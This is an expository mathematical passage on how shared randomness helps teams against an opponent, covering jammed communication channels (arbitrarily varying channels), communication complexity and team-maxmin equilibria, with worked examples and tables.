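Teammates who cannot predict each other lose out in problems of any size, not just in small ones like the matching game. Radio engineers face this difficulty when someone jams a link. The receiver can read a transmission only if he knows which code the sender is using, and both want to keep the jammer from knowing it. In 1960 David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian modeled this problem mathematically. Work on their model, and later on a similar problem about computers, showed that a team often needs only a few dozen shared random bits, even when it has astronomically many joint actions. Only some teams can generate these bits themselves.

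### A channel that the opponent controls

The 1960 model is the *arbitrarily varying channel*, whose history Nötzel, Wiese and Boche recount in *The Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channel* (2018). At each use of the channel, the sender transmits a symbol x, the jammer chooses a state s, and the receiver gets a symbol y with probability w(y | x, s). The sender has n uses to convey one of N equally likely messages. She and the receiver agree on a code, which gives each message a *codeword* of n symbols and gives the receiver a rule for turning the n outputs back into a message. The jammer knows the code but sees neither the message nor the transmission, and he can change the state freely from one use to the next. The team's payoff is the probability that the receiver decodes the message correctly.

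The *rate* of a code is log₂(N)/n, the number of bits it carries per use of the channel. The *capacity* of the channel is the highest rate at which the team can bring the probability of error towards zero by increasing n, whatever the jammer does.

The capacity depends on how the team may randomise. The sender and the receiver can each toss private coins, which gives what information theorists call a stochastic code. Or they can pick a whole code together at random and hide the choice from the jammer, which gives a random code. Vora and Kulkarni (2019), in *Minimax Theorems for Finite Blocklength Lossy Joint Source-Channel Coding over an AVC*, match these with the behavioural and mixed strategies of game theory, so a random code is a joint strategy and needs shared randomness. Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian found the capacity for random codes:

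C = max over P of (min over q of I(X; Y)).

Here P is the distribution of the sender's symbols, q is the jammer's distribution over states, and I(X; Y) is the mutual information between the channel's input X and output Y. The formula is the value of a zero-sum game played over a single use of the channel.

### Adding a fake codeword

The simplest channel on which shared randomness matters is the adder channel. The sender puts in 0 or 1, the jammer picks 0 or 1, and the receiver gets the sum. He learns the sender's input if the sum is 0 or 2, but learns nothing if it is 1, since either the sender or the jammer may have contributed the 1.

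Suppose the sender and the receiver share n secret fair coin tosses, one for each use of the channel. Before transmitting each bit of her codeword, the sender flips it if its toss came up tails. Whatever bit the jammer has chosen, the transmitted bit is equally likely to equal it or differ from it. If they are equal, the output is 0 or 2, and the receiver can read the transmitted bit and undo the flip. If they differ, the output is 1 and the bit is lost. So each bit of the codeword gets through with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and a channel that erases half its bits at random has a capacity of 1/2 bit per use. The team cannot do better, because a jammer who tosses a fair coin at every use turns the adder into this erasing channel. The formula gives the same value. With fair coins on both sides, the outputs 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the output has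 3/2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the input leaves 1 bit, and the difference is 1/2.

Without shared randomness the capacity is 0. The jammer picks one of the N messages at random, encodes it exactly as the sender would, and uses the resulting codeword as his sequence of states. The receiver gets the sum of two codewords, and nothing in a sum shows which term came from whom. Even if he can work out both messages, he can only guess which is the real one. The two messages differ with probability 1 − 1/N, so he goes wrong with probability at least

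(1 − 1/N)/2.

That is 1/4 for two messages and close to 1/2 for many, and a longer code doesn't help. The sender's private coins don't help either, because the jammer can toss coins with the same probabilities and imitate her randomised encoding. If the sender and the receiver share a secret string that determines which bits she flips, the jammer can still send a codeword, but he has to guess the flips, and his codeword looks like noise to the receiver.

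### Ericson's condition and Ahlswede's dichotomy

In 1985 Ericson stated in general terms what makes this trick possible. A channel is *symmetrizable* if the jammer has some rule u(s | x) for drawing a state s from an input symbol x, such that for every two inputs x and x′ and every output y

Σₛ u(s | x′) w(y | x, s) = Σₛ u(s | x) w(y | x′, s).

On the left, the sender transmits x and the jammer imitates x′. On the right, the sender transmits x′ and the jammer imitates x. If the two sides always match, the receiver cannot tell from the output whether the sender transmitted x or x′. On the adder channel, the jammer imitates x by using s = x. On a noisy channel, he may have to draw his states at random.

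Ericson showed that a symmetrizable channel has zero capacity without shared randomness, and in 1988 Csiszár and Narayan proved the converse. In *Capacity Results for Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels* (2012), Bjelaković, Boche and Sommerfeld state that the capacity without shared randomness is positive exactly when the channel is not symmetrizable, and that it then equals the capacity with shared randomness. Ahlswede had already proved in 1978 that the capacity without shared randomness is either zero or equal to the capacity with it, a result called his *dichotomy*.

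The comparison is easy to make for three channels that carry single bits:

| What the jammer can do | Symmetrizable? | Capacity with shared randomness | Capacity without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0 or 1 to the sender's bit | Yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| Flip the sender's bit whenever he likes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Make the bit flip with any probability up to 1/4 | No | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A jammer who can flip bits freely can turn the output into pure noise by tossing a fair coin at each use to decide whether to flip, and no shared secret can repair that. A jammer who can flip each bit with probability at most 1/4 cannot make a transmitted 0 look like a 1, because each bit arrives as sent with probability at least 3/4. The adder channel is the only one of the three where the jammer can imitate the sender but cannot reduce the output to pure noise.

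Capacity without shared randomness can therefore jump when the channel changes slightly. Suppose that on the adder channel the jammer's 1 gets lost one time in a million and counts as 0. He can then no longer imitate a 1 perfectly, so the channel is not symmetrizable. He can still make his contribution a fair coin toss, so the capacity with shared randomness is still 1/2, and by the dichotomy the capacity without it rises from 0 to 1/2. Capacity describes very long codes, however. In a block of 10,000 uses the defect shows up with probability at most 1 percent, so the error probability is still at least 24 percent. Nötzel and colleagues prove, for a broader class of channels that also have an eavesdropper, that such jumps can occur only where the link to the receiver is symmetrizable. They regard the jumps as a real design problem and point out that a small amount of shared randomness removes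 them.

### How many joint actions a team needs

The secret string used one shared bit for each use of the channel, but far fewer are enough. The argument applies to any game between a team and an opponent with payoffs between 0 and 1. Let v be the coordinated value and k the number of the opponent's actions.

The team's best joint strategy may spread its probability over too many joint actions to write down. Suppose we draw m joint actions independently from this strategy and put them in a list. The team's new strategy is to pick one entry from the list uniformly at random. The opponent may see the list, but not which entry the team picked.

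Consider one of the opponent's actions, j. The payoff of each drawn entry against j is a random number between 0 and 1 whose expected value is at least v. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random numbers, gives

P(the list's average payoff against j is v − e or less) ≤ exp(−2me²).

The opponent has k actions, so the probability that the list falls short by e or more against at least one of them is at most k × exp(−2me²). This is less than 1 as soon as

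m > ln(k)/(2e²).

If a random list has less than a 100 percent chance of being bad, at least one good list exists. The team can agree on a good list beforehand and guarantee more than v − e.

With k = 1,000 and e = 0.05, the bound is 6.908/0.005 = 1,381.6, so 1,382 entries are enough. Eleven shared coin tosses can pick one of 2,048 entries, and a list of that length reduces the loss to about 0.041. The team doesn't have to search hard for a good list, because a random list of 2,303 entries has at least a 99 percent chance of being good. Twelve tosses are enough to pick an entry from a list of that length.

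The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of options the opponent has and does not depend on the number of joint actions open to the team. The number of shared bits therefore grows like the logarithm of that logarithm.

The bound is often larger than necessary. Suppose two teammates must tune to the same one of 20 frequencies, while the opponent can block any 10 of them, which he can do in 184,756 ways. For e = 0.1 the bound is 607 entries, although a list of the 20 frequencies gives the full value of 1/2. But the list in this game must still grow with the logarithm of the number of the opponent's actions. If it contains only 10 different frequencies, the opponent blocks all of them and the team gets nothing. With 2t frequencies, of which he can block t, the list must contain more than t different ones, and t is roughly half the base-2 logarithm of the number of his actions.

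Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994), proved the bound for ordinary two-player games by this argument, and they note that Althöfer found it independently. They wanted it for a game that Yao had introduced, in which one player chooses a program and the other chooses an input that the program may get wrong. Optimal strategies in such games can be too long to write down, but a computer can store a short list. The argument applies to a team if we treat the team's joint actions as the actions of one player. It also works for the opponent, with the number of the team's joint actions in place of k.

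### Ahlswede's proof

In a block of n uses, a jammer that chooses between two states each time has 2ⁿ possible sequences, so ln(k) is 0.693 × n. A joint action of the team is a complete code. By the sampling bound, a list of about 0.35 × n/e² codes does almost as well as the best random code, and the number of shared bits the sender and receiver need to pick a code is log₂ of the list's length. For a million uses and e = 0.01, the list has about 3.5 billion codes, so they need 32 shared bits, whereas the secret string for the adder channel would have taken a million. Making the block a hundred times longer adds only 7 bits.

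This is essentially the first half of Ahlswede's 1978 proof, known as the *random code reduction*. It predates Lipton and Young's theorem and also works by sampling from a good joint strategy and counting the opponent's options. The second half removes the shared randomness. The sender tosses 32 private coins, sends the result to the receiver in a short first message, and then uses the code with that number for the rest of the block. If the channel has any capacity without shared randomness, the first message gets through reliably. Its length grows only with the logarithm of n, so the fraction of the block it takes up shrinks to zero, and the team gets the full capacity for random codes. On a symmetrizable channel, this method fails because the jammer can fake the first message.

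The sender doesn't need to hide the first message, because the jammer in this model isn't listening. If all messages are equally likely, she doesn't need to toss coins either. She can let the first 32 bits of the message choose the code for the rest, since the jammer cannot predict those bits any better than coin tosses. Ahlswede arrived at a deterministic code this way. The team can use the randomness in the messages because the criterion of success averages over them.

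If the team must instead do well on the *worst* message with a deterministic code, it has no such randomness and the problem becomes much harder. Ahlswede showed that a formula for this capacity would also give one for Shannon's zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which an ordinary noisy channel can carry messages with no errors. Nötzel and colleagues described that problem as open for half a century.

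A few bits sent on one link can also make another link usable. Nötzel and colleagues analyse an example, discovered by Boche and Wyrembelski, in which a sender must get a message past a jammer and keep it secret from an eavesdropper. One of her links is hard to jam but leaks everything to the eavesdropper. On the other, the jammer can impersonate her. Neither link alone can carry a secret message. If she uses the leaky link to tell the receiver which code she will use on the other, the receiver can distinguish her transmissions from the jammer's, and the secret gets through. The eavesdropper also learns which code she will use, but this does no harm as long as the eavesdropper cannot inform the jammer.

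### Worst-case inputs

Computer scientists came to the same idea by a different route. Suppose Alice and Bob, at two distant computers, each hold a string of n bits and want to compute something that depends on both strings, sending each other as few bits as possible. They may toss coins, but on *every* pair of strings they must be right with a probability of at least, say, 2/3. This is the same as playing against an opponent who knows their procedure, picks the strings, and cannot see the coins. The payoff is the probability of a correct answer. (Writers on this subject call coins that Alice and Bob both see "public". They are public to the two of them only, and count as shared randomness here, since the choice of strings cannot depend on them.)

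The opponent has 2²ⁿ pairs of strings to choose from. A procedure that uses any amount of shared randomness is a joint strategy, and the sampling bound replaces it with a list of about 0.69 × n/δ² deterministic procedures, at a cost of δ in the probability of error. Alice can pick an entry with private coins and tell Bob its number. Newman proved this in 1991, and *Amortized communication complexity of an equality predicate* (2012) states the theorem as

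private cost at error ε + δ < shared cost at error ε + O(log n + log(1/δ)),

where O(…) stands for at most a constant times what is in the brackets. For strings of a million bits and δ = 0.01, Alice's number takes 33 bits. It doesn't matter who overhears it, because the opponent has already chosen the strings.

The standard example is testing whether the two strings are equal. With shared randomness, Alice and Bob look at the same random string r. Each counts the positions where both r and their own string have a 1, and reports only whether the count is odd or even. If the strings are equal, the reports always agree. If the strings differ anywhere, the reports disagree with probability exactly 1/2, so after two rounds a difference goes unnoticed with probability 1/4, however long the strings are. If Alice and Bob have only private coins but can talk, Alice first sends the 33-bit number and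 then her two report bits. Comparing two strings of a million bits this way takes 35 bits, with an error probability of at most 0.26.

### When teammates cannot reach each other

When Yao founded communication complexity in 1979, he asked what happens if Alice and Bob cannot talk to each other. Each sends one message to a referee, who must announce whether their strings are equal. With shared randomness nothing changes, because each can send the referee two bits to compare. With private coins, Newman's method fails because Bob has to follow the procedure Alice picks, but she can send its number only to the referee.

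The answer came seventeen years later, in 1996, when Ambainis found a procedure that uses on the order of √n bits (Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck, *Equality, Revisited*, 2015). Alice and Bob first stretch their strings with an error-correcting code, so that any two different strings end up differing in at least a third of their positions. Each writes the result into a square grid. Alice sends the referee a random row of hers, Bob sends a random column of his, and both say which one they sent. A row and a column cross in one cell, so the referee can compare the two grids at one random position. If the strings differ, the cells disagree at least a third of the time, and three repetitions are enough to detect a difference with probability above 2/3. For strings of a million bits, a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 is large enough, and each player sends about 12,000 bits over the three repetitions, compared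 with 2 bits with shared randomness.

Newman and Szegedy proved in the same year that nobody can do essentially better, and Babai and Kimmel soon gave a simpler proof. Bottesch and colleagues have another, which shows what the private coins fail to supply. Suppose Alice's message has *a* bits and Bob's has *b*, and Bob sends many messages about the same string, tossing fresh coins for each. Alice's message contains only *a* bits of information, so it can't be strongly related to all of Bob's. After some multiple of *a* messages from Bob, his next one gives the referee almost no new information about hers. Fixing the earlier messages at typical values narrows down the possible strings by only about *a* × *b* bits, so if *a* × *b* is much smaller than *n*, a vast number of strings remain.

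Among these strings, Alice's and Bob's messages are nearly independent of each other even when both hold the same string. The referee therefore cannot tell this case from one in which Alice and Bob drew their strings separately and almost certainly hold different ones. So a × b must be at least on the order of n, and the longer message at least on the order of √n. Ambainis's method also works if one of them sends about log n bits and the other n/log n.

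Equality is an extreme case, because shared randomness reduced the communication it needs from n bits to a constant. *Shared vs Private Randomness in Distributed Interactive Proofs* (2020) cites a theorem of Babai and Kimmel that, in the referee model, private coins cannot reduce the communication for any problem below about the square root of what a deterministic protocol needs. Bottesch and colleagues add that virtually all commonly studied models stronger than the referee model can simulate shared randomness with O(log n) extra bits. The referee model is unusual for the same reason as the adder channel, which is that the team needs very few shared bits but has no way to pass them from one member to the other.

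### Imperfectly shared randomness

Two people who cannot communicate may still observe related events. Boche and Nötzel (2018), in *Arbitrarily Small Amounts of Correlation for Arbitrarily Varying Quantum Channels*, give the example of temperatures at two nearby places, which are related but seldom identical. If every combination of readings has some positive probability, the two people cannot extract from them even one random bit on which they are practically certain to agree. Against a jammer, however, the readings are just as useful as a perfect shared source. Ahlswede and Cai proved this for ordinary channels, and Boche and Nötzel extended it to quantum ones. The sender and receiver reach the full capacity for random codes even if they get only one pair of readings for every thousand, or every million, uses of the channel.

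The adder channel shows how this is possible. Suppose the sender and the receiver each see a fair coin at every use, and their coins agree 60 percent of the time. To send a single bit, the sender transmits her own coins for a 0, or the opposite of her coins for a 1. The receiver looks only at the outputs 0 and 2, which reveal what she transmitted, and counts how often her transmitted value matches his coin. The two should match 60 percent of the time for a 0 and 40 percent for a 1. The jammer decides which transmitted values become visible, but his choices are independent of both sets of coins, so he cannot change these percentages. With 800 uses per bit, the receiver gets the bit wrong less than once in ten thousand times. The 32 bits that choose a code for a block of a million uses then take up 25,600 uses, under 3 percent of the block, and the rest can run at nearly 1/2 bit per use.

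The same kind of source also solves the referee's problem. *On the Role of Shared Randomness in Simultaneous Communication* (2015) shows that any source whose two halves are not independent allows Alice and Bob to test equality with a constant number of bits. They assign a pair of coins to each of the 2ⁿ possible strings, and each reports their own coin from the pair for their string. If the strings are equal, the two reports come from the same pair and are correlated. Otherwise they are independent. With coins that agree 60 percent of the time, both reports are heads with probability 0.3 if the strings are equal and 0.25 if they are not, so the referee needs on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 rounds to tell the difference. Alice and Bob send few bits but use an enormous number of coins.

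### Minimax theorems for long codes

With private randomness alone, the order of commitment matters to a sender and a receiver, as it does to Ada and Bertrand. Jose and Kulkarni (2018), in *Shannon meets von Neumann*, trace this to the formula for the error probability, which multiplies the sender's probabilities by the receiver's. The *upper value* is the lowest error probability the team can guarantee if it commits first. The *lower value* is the error probability if the jammer commits first. By the minimax theorem, the team could also guarantee the lower value with shared randomness, so the gap between the two values is how much shared randomness reduces the error probability. Jose and Kulkarni, and then Vora and Kulkarni, asked how this gap changes as the codes get longer.

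Jose and Kulkarni let the jammer choose one state, possibly at random, which then stays fixed for the whole block. Suppose the sender can transmit a ten-bit number on either of two frequencies at every use, and the jammer has filled one of them with noise. A code that has to work whichever frequency is jammed can carry 6 bits per use. The sender divides her transmissions evenly between the frequencies, so half the numbers arrive, and her choice of frequency carries one more bit. A code designed for a particular jammed frequency can carry just over 10. A rate of 8 is too high for a code that works in both cases, so the sender tosses a private coin to choose which frequency to rely on, and the message gets through if the jammer has filled the other one with noise. The jammer can toss a coin too, so the error probability is 1/2 whoever commits first.

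They proved that for all but finitely many rates, the upper and lower values converge to the same limit as n grows. With two states, this limit is 0 below the rate that works for both, 1 above the smaller of the two individual capacities, and 1/2 in between. With more states, it rises in more steps. The sender's private coin can replace a shared one because she begins with a short message telling the receiver which set of states her code is designed for. Von Neumann's theorem, applied to the choice between these sets, then shows that her randomization is optimal.

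The theorem does not settle whether the values meet at the rates where the limit jumps, which in the example are 6 and a little over 10. If the team is judged by its worst message instead of its average, there is always an interval of rates where the values do not meet. The proof also relies on the sender's private coin, and Jose and Kulkarni could not obtain similar results for deterministic codes.

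Vora and Kulkarni let the jammer change the state at every use, as in the original model of 1960. Their sender transmits k symbols in n uses, and the receiver may reproduce them with distortion up to d. Let C be the capacity and R(d) the number of bits needed to describe one symbol with distortion d. Both values tend to 0 if k/n tends to a limit below C/R(d), and to 1 if the limit is above it. If k/n differs from C/R(d) by an amount proportional to 1/√n, both values tend to the same number strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses Ahlswede's two steps, with a list on which the number of codes is proportional to n, and the sender first transmits the number of the chosen code.

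The adder channel shows that the theorem needs its assumption that the channel is not symmetrizable. At any positive rate below 1/2, the lower value tends to 0, because shared randomness would make the code reliable. The upper value stays at about 1/2 or more, because the jammer can send a fake codeword. The gain from shared randomness therefore stays at least about 1/2, however long the block is. Above a rate of 1/2 the gain vanishes, but only because a jammer who tosses fair coins defeats every code.

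Jose and Kulkarni's theorem needs no such assumption, only that some positive rate works for all the states, which is easily true of the adder channel. A jammer who must stick to a single state can't imitate a codeword, because he can't change his state along with it. The sender can begin by transmitting a 0, so that the first output is the jammer's state. The receiver then subtracts that state from every later output, and the channel carries almost 1 bit per use.

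## 1997 to 2019: What a team loses when its members must randomise separately

Some teams can agree on a plan, but once play begins each member has only private randomness, like the sender and the receiver on the adder channel. In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) study such teams with any number of members and a single opponent. They start from the product strategies that guarantee the independent value, which they call *team-maxmin* strategies. The matching game has only one, in which Ada and Bertrand each toss a fair coin.

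They prove that every team-maxmin strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with some strategy of the opponent, and they call the combination a *team-maxmin equilibrium*. For a single player this follows from the minimax theorem, but that theorem does not hold for product strategies, so a team needs a different argument.

No Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff than a team-maxmin equilibrium. In any equilibrium, the opponent's strategy is a best reply to the team's, so the team gets what its strategy guarantees. No product strategy guarantees more than the independent value, which is the team's payoff in a team-maxmin equilibrium. In the matching game this payoff is 1/4, while the equilibrium in which Ada and Bertrand always say Heads and the opponent always says Tails gives the team 0.

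### Two tables and one opponent

*On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) gives a proof that is easy to follow when the team has two members. Let a* and b* be Ada's and Bertrand's parts of a team-maxmin strategy, V the independent value, and u(a, b, z) the team's expected payoff when Ada plays a, Bertrand plays b and the opponent plays z.

Imagine that the opponent plays at two tables at once and must use the same strategy z at both. At one table Ada plays whatever she likes while her partner is stuck with b*. At the other Bertrand plays whatever he likes while his partner is stuck with a*. The team's total payoff is

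u(a, b*, z) + u(a*, b, z).

The team can guarantee 2V by playing a* and b*. Suppose it could guarantee more, say 2V + d, by playing a′ and b′. Then Ada and Bertrand could also do better in the original game. Each would privately switch to the new strategy with a small probability ε and otherwise keep the old one. Neither switches with probability (1 − ε)², exactly one switches with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and both switch with probability ε². If L is the lowest payoff in the game, their expected payoff is at least

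(1 − ε)²V + ε(1 − ε)(2V + d) + ε²L = V + ε(1 − ε)d − ε²(V − L).

For small ε, the term with d outweighs the last term, so the team would guarantee more than V. This is impossible because V is the most a product strategy can guarantee. The value of the two-table game is therefore exactly 2V.

By the minimax theorem, the opponent has a strategy z* that holds the team to at most 2V over both tables. If Bertrand plays b*, his table yields at least V, so Ada's table yields at most V whatever she does. She cannot gain by switching alone, and by the same argument neither can Bertrand. If both stick to their parts, each table yields exactly V. The opponent cannot hold the team to less, so he has no reason to switch either. The three strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

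Von Stengel and Koller proved the theorem by linear programming, for games with finitely many actions. Iimura's proof uses Maurice Sion's more general minimax theorem, so it also covers players who choose from a continuous range, such as firms setting prices. Besides some technical conditions, the team's payoff must be convex in the opponent's choice and concave in each member's own choice, meaning that a compromise between two choices pays at least the average of their payoffs. The payoff need not be concave in the members' choices taken together. Ada's and Bertrand's probabilities of saying Heads in the matching game meet the condition, since the payoff is a straight-line function of each probability when the other is held fixed.

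Iimura also derives a restricted minimax theorem from the proof. If at most one team member at a time may depart from a team-maxmin strategy, the order of commitment does not matter. The order matters in the full game only because several members can change their strategies together.

The proof considers only small changes in strategy, so a* and b* need not be the best strategies available. In *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) proved that any product strategy extends to an approximate equilibrium if small changes would barely improve its guarantee. "Always Heads" meets this condition in the matching game. If Ada and Bertrand each switch to Tails with probability ε, their guarantee rises from 0 to only ε², which is negligible compared with ε, and this is why the worthless equilibrium exists.

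Equilibria of this kind are much easier to find than the best one. The methods of Anagnostides and colleagues find an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1 over the permitted error, while finding a team-maxmin strategy is at least as hard as any problem in NP. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to games that move from state to state over many rounds. Each teammate repeatedly adjusts their own strategy by a small step, and the opponent replies. The running time grows with the total number of actions across teammates, not with the number of combinations of those actions.

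### Stopping one teammate but not two

The opponent's strategy in a team-maxmin equilibrium need not be his safest one. The matching game doesn't show this because its symmetry makes a fair coin both his equilibrium strategy and his safest strategy. Suppose instead that a match on Heads still gives the team 1, but a match on Tails gives it 2.

With private coins, Ada and Bertrand should each say Heads with probability 2 − √2, about 0.586. They then expect 0.586² = 0.343 if the opponent says Heads and 2 × 0.414² = 0.343 if he says Tails. In equilibrium, the opponent also says Heads with probability 0.586. Ada then earns 0.343 on average whichever word she says, as long as Bertrand keeps his probabilities, and the same is true for Bertrand if Ada keeps hers.

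The opponent does worse if the two of them switch to Tails together, because they then win 2 with probability 0.414 and so expect 0.828. His safest strategy is to say Heads with probability 2/3, which limits the team to an expected 2/3 at most. But this strategy is not part of an equilibrium with private coins, because Ada would then gain by always saying Heads. She would expect 0.391 from Heads and 0.276 from Tails.

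| Opponent's probability of Heads | Ada alone can get | Both together can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.586 (equilibrium) | 0.343 | 0.828 |
| 0.667 (safest) | 0.391 | 0.667 |

The equilibrium strategy protects the team's opponent only if he is sure the teammates cannot change their strategies together. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, suggests using the word "equilibrium" with care here, because the minimax theorem can fail for product strategies, in which each teammate randomises separately.

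The example comes from *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016), which uses it to repair an earlier proof that a team's best private probabilities can be irrational even if every payoff is a whole number. When the payoffs are whole numbers, there is always a best joint strategy with rational probabilities, because it solves a linear program. Here, both members play Heads with probability 2/3 and both play Tails with probability 1/3.

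### The gain is the cost of committing first

Ada and Bertrand get 1/4 if they must fix their private coins first, and 1/2 if the opponent must commit first. The second number is also their coordinated value, and it has to be. Write P for a joint strategy, x for a product strategy and z for a strategy of the opponent. Then

coordinated value = max over P of (min over z of u(P, z))
= min over z of (max over P of u(P, z))
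= min over z of (max over x of u(x, z)).

The second line follows from the first by the minimax theorem, which applies because the joint strategies form a convex set. The third follows from the second because a team that already knows z gains nothing from randomness, so product strategies do as well as joint ones.

The last line is what a team with private coins gets if the opponent commits first. If the team commits first, it gets the independent value. So the gain from shared randomness equals what a team without it loses by committing first instead of second. In the game where Tails pays 2, the gain is 0.667 − 0.343 = 0.324.

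The gain from shared randomness is zero exactly when at least one optimal joint strategy is a product strategy, in which the team members randomise independently. If such a strategy exists, the team can guarantee the coordinated value with private coins. Conversely, if the gain is zero, the team's best product strategy guarantees the coordinated value, so it is an optimal joint strategy.

This gives a quick test, which starts by listing the combinations of actions that earn the team the full coordinated value against a safest strategy for the opponent. A team strategy that guarantees this value can use only combinations on the list, since all others earn less. Members who randomise separately sometimes play every combination of the actions they each use, so all of these must be on the list. In the matching game, the list contains only "both Heads" and "both Tails". If either teammate used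 both words, they would sometimes mismatch, so without shared randomness they could reach the coordinated value only by playing one fixed pair of words. A fixed pair guarantees nothing, so shared randomness must help.

The test also works when the gain is less obvious. Suppose two guards protect a building with three doors, an intruder picks a door, and the guards win if at least one of them is there. With shared randomness, they can cover a random pair of doors and win with probability 2/3. The intruder can hold them to 2/3 by picking a door at random, and against that strategy the guards reach 2/3 only if they always stand at different doors.

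If guards randomise separately and never choose the same door, they must divide the doors between them, so one guard has a single door and the other has at most two. One of those two doors has a guard at most half of the time, so private randomness cannot achieve the required 2/3.

The guards lose little, though, if they plan well. Suppose one guard chooses between doors 1 and 2 and the other between doors 3 and 2, and each takes the door the other never visits with probability 0.618. Doors 1 and 3 are then each guarded with probability 0.618, and door 2 with probability 1 − 0.618² = 0.618. No other pair of private strategies guarantees more. If both guards picked each door with equal probability, they would guarantee only 5/9, or 0.556. Agreeing in advance on who covers which doors, even if the intruder knows the agreement, closes more than half of the gap between 0.556 and the 0.667 they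 could guarantee with shared randomness.

### When private coins are enough

The team gains nothing from shared randomness if the game has a saddle point in product strategies. This is a product strategy x for the team and a strategy z for the opponent such that the opponent cannot do better against x, and no combination of the team's actions does better against z. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, no member can gain by changing strategy alone, but several members might gain by changing together. This weaker condition is why every finite game has a team-maxmin equilibrium, but many have no saddle point in product strategies.

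In an example from Basilico and colleagues, the team scores whenever its two members choose the same action, whatever the opponent does. The members agree on an action beforehand and always score. In other games, only one member needs to randomise. Suppose the team wins only when Ada matches the opponent's word and Bertrand says Heads. If Bertrand always says Heads and Ada tosses a private coin, the team wins half the time, which is also the coordinated value.

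Another sufficient condition is that payoffs add up across members, meaning that the team's payoff has the form

u(a₁, …, aₖ, b) = f₁(a₁, b) + … + fₖ(aₖ, b),

where aᵢ is member i's action and b is the opponent's. As in polymatrix games, what a joint strategy earns against any action b then depends only on how often each member plays each action. Members who play their actions equally often but independently earn the same, so private coins can match any joint strategy.

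How much the guards lose by randomising separately depends on the scoring. If the intruder drops one bag of loot for each guard at his door, the payoff is the number of guards there, which is additive. Two guards who each privately pick a random door then collect 2/3 of a bag on average, whichever door the intruder uses, and no joint strategy can guarantee more. They sometimes pick the same door, but they collect two bags if the intruder uses it. If instead one guard is enough to stop the intruder, a second guard at the same door is wasted, so the team has a reason to coordinate.

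The two-table game was also additive, since Ada's and Bertrand's choices affected different tables. That is why the value of 2V could be compared with what they could do by randomising separately.

### From a joint strategy to private coins

When a team's payoffs are not additive, one way to bound its loss is to start from the best joint strategy and build a product strategy that does not do much worse.

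The obvious way to randomise separately is for each member to draw privately, using their own probabilities from the joint strategy, but this can lose most of the team's guaranteed payoff. Suppose Ada and Bertrand win 1 if they and their opponent all say Heads, 9 if all three say Tails, and nothing otherwise. Under their best joint strategy, they both say Heads with probability 0.9 and both say Tails with probability 0.1, which guarantees 0.9. If each privately says Tails with probability 0.1, they both say it only once in a hundred times, and the opponent can hold them to 0.09 by saying Tails. The rarer the double Tails is in the joint strategy, the larger the fraction of it they lose by drawing privately. Schulman and Vazirani (2019) therefore point out in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* that this method cannot give any bound on the loss.

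They found a method that does. Suppose the team has k members with m actions each, and let pᵢ(a) be the probability that member i plays action a under the joint strategy P. Member i now plays a with probability at least

pᵢ(a)^(1/k) ÷ m^(1 − 1/k).

These numbers add up to at most 1, by a standard inequality about averages of powers, and the member can spread any remaining probability over the actions in any way. Multiplying over all members shows that the probability of the combination a₁, …, aₖ is now at least

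m^(1 − k) × (p₁(a₁) × … × pₖ(aₖ))^(1/k).

Under P, the combination cannot be more likely than any single action in it, so each of the k factors in the brackets is at least P(a₁, …, aₖ), and so is the kth root of their product. Hence the new strategy plays every combination at least m^(1 − k) times as often as the joint strategy. Taking roots raises the small probabilities most, which prevents rare combinations from becoming almost impossible.

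Basilico and colleagues have a simpler method with the same worst case. One member plays each action with the same overall probability as in the joint strategy, and the others choose uniformly among the actions they used in it. For any combination in the joint strategy, the first member plays their part with at least the probability of the whole combination, and each other member plays theirs with probability at least 1/m. Every combination therefore again has at least m^(1 − k) times its original probability.

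In the game where Tails pays 9, the methods give the following results:

| Strategy | Ada says Heads | Bertrand says Heads | Payoff if opponent says Heads | Payoff if opponent says Tails | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint strategy | 0.9 | 0.9, always agreeing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Own probabilities, privately | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One keeps them, one uniform | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
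| Roots, rescaled to add to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

Basilico and colleagues' method keeps exactly half of the coordinated value, the least the bound allows with two members and two actions. The square roots happen to give the best product strategy for this game.

If no payoff is negative, it follows that

independent value ≥ coordinated value ÷ m^(k − 1).

Basilico and colleagues call the ratio of the two values the *price of uncorrelation* and count the opponent among the n players, so their bound is m^(n − 2). A larger version of the matching game attains it. Suppose there are m words and the team wins only if everyone, including the opponent, says the same one. A team with shared randomness picks one word at random and wins with probability 1/m. With private randomness, the team does best when each of its k members picks a word at random, and they all say the opponent's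 word with probability 1/mᵏ. For ten words, the probability of winning with shared randomness is 0.1 for a team of any size, while with private randomness it is 0.01 for a team of two and 0.001 for a team of three.

For two teammates, the ratio is larger with ten words than with two, but the gain is smaller (0.09 instead of 0.25) because a team playing with ten words seldom wins, even with shared randomness. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding 1 to every payoff would leave the game strategically the same, but would reduce the ratio with ten words from 10 to about 1.09.

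The two methods give different guarantees when the members have different numbers of actions. If one member has 2 actions and the other has 50, Schulman and Vazirani's bound guarantees a tenth of the coordinated value, because the geometric mean of 2 and 50 is 10. If the member with 50 actions instead keeps their probabilities from the coordinated strategy and the other chooses by tossing a fair coin, the team is guaranteed half of the coordinated value.

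### Two teams that both lack a shared coin

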